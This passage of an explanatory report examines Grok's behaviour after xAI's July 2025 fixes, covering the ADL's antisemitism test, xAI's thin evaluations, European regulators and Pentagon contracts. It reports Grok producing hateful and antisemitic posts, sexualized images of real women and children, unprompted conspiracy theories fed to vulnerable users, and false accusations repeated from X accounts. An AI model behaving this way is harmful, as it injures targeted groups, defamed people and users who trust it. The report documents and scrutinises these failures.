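Reports from 2026 are vaguer. According to Коммерсантъ, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier accused X on January 8 of letting Grok generate antisemitic statements and sexual images of children. In March Sky News reported that X's safety teams were urgently investigating "hate-filled, racist posts" that Grok had written in response to users' prompts. Reuters' *X investigating “racist and offensive” posts generated by Grok AI chatbot* (2026) repeated this report, but cautioned that Reuters could not immediately verify the video attached to the story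 and that X and xAI had not replied. If the posts answered prompts that asked for racism, they were more like the replies users had always been able to coax out of Grok than like its remark about Cindy Steinberg's surname.

Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, reported behavior closer to that remark. Its assessment of Grok concludes that in conversations about mental health the chatbot "introduces conspiratorial ideas" without prompting and builds on users' delusions. These were not political questions, and the reviewers' judgment that Grok was unprompted is hard to check without the transcripts. Still, unprompted conspiracy theories were the part of the July behavior that imitation explained worst, and this outside group reported them six months after the fix.

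After the fixes, Grok continued to repeat false claims from X users. When the activist Charlie Kirk was killed in September 2025, it named an innocent Canadian as the murderer, repeating a claim that began with an account posing as a television station. In April 2026 it gave readers of a Kyoto newspaper a false account of the paper's poll, describing two candidates for governor as tied when the article put the incumbent ahead. An election watcher traced the error to an account that supported the other candidate. Grok had picked up Steinberg's name from a troll in the same way in July 2025. The later cases did not involve antisemitism, but they suggest that xAI's new instruction to presume that X users are biased was not enough. They support part of xAI's original account, which had stressed the bot's susceptibility to other people's posts, but cast doubt on its claim to have fixed the problem.

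### The Anti-Defamation League's test

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) ran the largest published test of how chatbots handle antisemitism in the months after the July fixes. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) covers more than 25,000 chats that researchers held with six models between August and October 2025. Grok came last with 21 points out of 100, and Claude came first with 80.

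The chats covered three kinds of content, divided into 37 narrower topics. "Anti-Jewish" meant classic tropes such as Jewish control of the media, "anti-Zionist" meant material that targets Zionism or Zionists, and "extremist" meant narratives from extremist movements of any political color. The researchers used five kinds of interaction: survey questions, open-ended prompts, multi-step conversations, document summaries and image interpretation. People and AI systems then evaluated the answers. Gizmodo's *The CEO of the ADL Said Elon Musk Is the 'Henry Ford'* mentions 15 tests, which are presumably the 15 combinations of content and interaction.

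A chatbot earned points for detecting a harmful or false theory and educating the user about it. Jewish Journal's *The Algorithm Knows* (2026) reports that Morgan Clark, one of the researchers, did not give full credit for a reply like "Sorry, I can't help with that", because she wanted models to debunk false premises and point users to reliable sources. A low score therefore does not by itself mean that a chatbot wrote antisemitic text, since a model that declined everything would also have scored badly.

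Grok scored zero on five of the 15 tests. The ADL described such scores as complete failures in which the answers "validated rather than countered biased narratives", so refusals don't explain Grok's low score. If the researchers divided their chats evenly, each model had about 280 chats per test, far too many for a zero to be bad luck.

Gizmodo reports that Grok answered the survey questions on anti-Jewish bias perfectly and those on anti-Zionist bias almost perfectly. If all 15 tests counted equally, these two would account for about 13 of Grok's 21 points, and its average on the rest would be under 10 out of 100. Every model tended to do best on surveys and worst on summaries, but Grok's gap was probably wider than most.

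Grok could reject a trope when asked directly whether it was true, but it went along with the same kind of idea when it appeared inside a longer task. This resembles its behavior on July 8, when it followed whatever the thread contained, and the later experiments by Liu and colleagues, in which bad examples in a conversation swayed Grok 4.1 but not several of its competitors. By August xAI had removed the instruction to reflect the tone of a post, but something in Grok still gave too much weight to the text it was given.

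Clark thinks training explains the difference between the models. She suggested that most companies train chatbots to give answers people find useful or agreeable, while Claude also checks its answers against principles drawn from human rights documents. That is plausible, but the ADL saw only the models' answers, which also depend on each company's system prompt. Grok's prompt at the time probably still permitted politically incorrect claims. The ADL's test could not separate the effects of training from those of the system prompt, though rerunning the same chats without system prompts would have come closer to doing so.

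The test has other limits. The ADL is a campaigning organization that has quarreled with Musk for years, although its chief executive once called him the Henry Ford of our time and the group defended him after his apparent Nazi salutes in January 2025. A third of the test content was anti-Zionist, and Gizmodo notes that anti-Zionism is different from antisemitism. People who disagree with the ADL about where to draw the line between them will disagree with some of its scores. That dispute does not explain why Grok came last, since it scored nearly perfectly on the survey questions about Zionism.

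The researchers meant to imitate average users rather than what the ADL calls "bad actors", so the test did not recreate July's trolling. That makes Grok's result worse, because nobody was trying to trick it. The ADL calls its findings "a moment in time", and Grok 4.1 had been out for more than two months when the ADL published them on January 28, 2026.

The ADL followed up that summer with a different study. It had asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok eight questions about Iran, Israel and the war of 2026 in English and Persian, and collected 800 answers between March 9 and 30. The Jerusalem Post's *World's top AI platforms ignore or deny antisemitism in Persian* reports that all four rejected antisemitic ideas less well in Persian than in English. When asked in Persian whether American behavior toward Iran was "Jewlike", a common slur in that language, the chatbots treated it as a question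 about political science. The study did not rank the chatbots as the ADL had the year before, so it does not show whether Grok had improved.

Israel National News' *AI chatbots consistently fail to identify, reject antisemitism in Persian* reports that Grok cited X users, including a Star Trek fan account and one that seemed to impersonate the Ayatollah. Language may also help explain Grok's Auschwitz denial, which it wrote in French, since developers do most of their safety training in English. However, French is far better represented in training data than Persian, so language would be at most a contributing factor.

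### What xAI measured

xAI's own documents do not allow a reader to check whether Grok became less likely to write hateful posts. The closest thing in them is the political bias test in the Grok 4 model card.

That test only compares the tone of answers to mirrored questions, so it would have missed the July failure. If a model answered both "Are conservatives more violent than liberals?" and the reversed question with the same sneer about Jews, the answers would match and the model would get 0, the best possible score. Some questions, such as whether a particular group runs Hollywood, also have no natural mirror image.

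Neither xAI's draft safety framework nor the filters it described for Grok 4 covered hate speech. For Grok 4.1, the company published evaluation results on users' preferences, emotional intelligence, creative writing and factual errors. Some of these evaluations would reward a pleasant manner, which offers little protection when Grok replies in a hostile thread.

This gap is odd because xAI had apologized for Grok's praise of Hitler and already had a test in its July ablations. It could have repeated them on every later model and published the rate of hateful replies each time. Outsiders would have learned more from one row of numbers in each model card than from the apology. They could also have seen whether the rate fell when xAI changed the prompt or only when it changed the model.

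### Courts, regulators and lawmakers

Governments on three continents reacted to Grok's posts, and several had powers that journalists and academics lack. The table lists the main steps taken outside the United States and the question each authority had to answer.

| Authority | What it did | Question it had to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish court, July 2025 | Ordered a block on Grok and the removal of 50 posts | Did Grok's posts insult the president and other protected figures? |
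| Paris prosecutors, November 2025 | Added the Auschwitz post to an existing case against X | Did X publish an illegal denial of the Holocaust? |
| European Commission, July 2025 onward | Received a complaint from Poland, later opened proceedings over images | Did X assess and reduce the risks of its service? |
| Irish data protection regulator, April 2025 | Opened an inquiry into the training of Grok on public posts | Did X use Europeans' personal data lawfully? |

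None of these questions is about what went wrong inside Grok, and none of the authorities has published an internal xAI record that would explain it.

The Turkish case was the quickest. Grok had written vulgar posts about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, his late mother and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, punishable by up to four years in prison, and Ankara's chief prosecutor opened an investigation. A court in such a case needs little evidence beyond the posts. Like Grok's insults against Donald Tusk, the posts are also evidence of a general change in the bot that week.

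French prosecutors already had a case open against X over digital offenses when Grok's Auschwitz post appeared, so they could add the post to it immediately. Інше ТВ reports that the European Commission also called Grok's output appalling and a breach of European rights and values. Holocaust denial is a crime in France whatever prompts it. The cause of Grok's post might matter later, for instance if prosecutors had to show that somebody at X knew Grok was likely to write such things. Internal test results would then become evidence, which is one of the few ways xAI's data could become public.

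Poland's complaint had more promise. After Grok insulted Polish politicians, Krzysztof Gawkowski, the minister for digital affairs, said he would ask the European Union to investigate xAI and warned that hate speech "driven by algorithms" had reached a higher level. Anadolu Agency's *DOSYA* (2026), a Turkish collection of reports on the affair, reports that Regnier confirmed the Commission had received Poland's letter and was taking it extremely seriously. He added that the EU's Digital Services Act requires X to assess and reduce the risk that Grok will spread illegal content or harm fundamental rights.

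That law is better suited than a criminal code to finding out what caused the posts. To show that it had reduced a risk, X would have to explain what it thought had gone wrong, and the Commission can demand internal documents. But the formal proceedings the Commission opened on January 26, 2026 focused on sexual images, Коммерсантъ reports. Since December, users had been getting Grok to undress real women and children in photographs. Common Sense Media cites one count that put requests for sexualized images at an average of nearly 6,700 an hour in early January. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Britain's privacy regulator opened an investigation. Regulators understandably turned to the more urgent scandal, but that left the antisemitic posts without a thorough official examination.

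The Irish inquiry is the only one of the four that concerns Grok's training. It is a privacy inquiry that began in April 2025, a month before the "white genocide" replies. A decision would have to describe which public posts X gave to xAI and for what purpose. That would fill one of the largest gaps in what outsiders know about Grok, even if the regulator never examined the antisemitic posts.

The letter that members of the US Congress sent Musk in July 2025 contained better questions about the cause than any of these proceedings. But without a subpoena, a company can ignore such questions or answer in generalities, and the senders have no way to verify a reply.

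### Government contracts

American agencies had more leverage over xAI than Congress did because they were customers. In an early setback for xAI, a contract to give Grok to staff of the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government, fell through after the July posts.

The loss was temporary, as a separate agreement with the GSA lets federal agencies use Grok for 42 cents, for unclassified work, until March 2027. In July 2025, the month of the apology, xAI announced Grok for Government and a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received the same kind of contract.

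On January 12, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would add Grok to its networks, including classified ones, and promised that its AI systems "will not be woke". Court filings in June showed that a government version of Grok had been part of Maven, a military targeting system, during operations against Iran in which American forces struck about 2,000 targets in four days. The same month, the Justice Department sided with xAI in a lawsuit over pollution from gas turbines at one of the company's data centers. Bode and Masnick, of the blog Techdirt, quote the department's argument that the case threatened the power supply for AI that "supports the Department of War's military operations".

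The cause of the July posts should matter a great deal to a buyer like this. If xAI was right and the fault lay in software that assembled prompts for a public reply bot, a government version that used different software and didn't read strangers' threads would never have been exposed to it. If training was part of the cause, the government version may share the weakness, because it probably runs on closely related weights. An analyst would give it documents and long conversations, the kinds of input Grok handled worst in the ADL's test.

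The Pentagon's purchases don't show whether it believed xAI's explanation or even asked for one. Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, observes that federal agencies went on adopting Grok with "limited public explanation or visible reassessment" while its failures multiplied. If the military evaluated Grok, the results could be the best outside evidence of how it behaves without X's prompts, but no such evaluation has been published.
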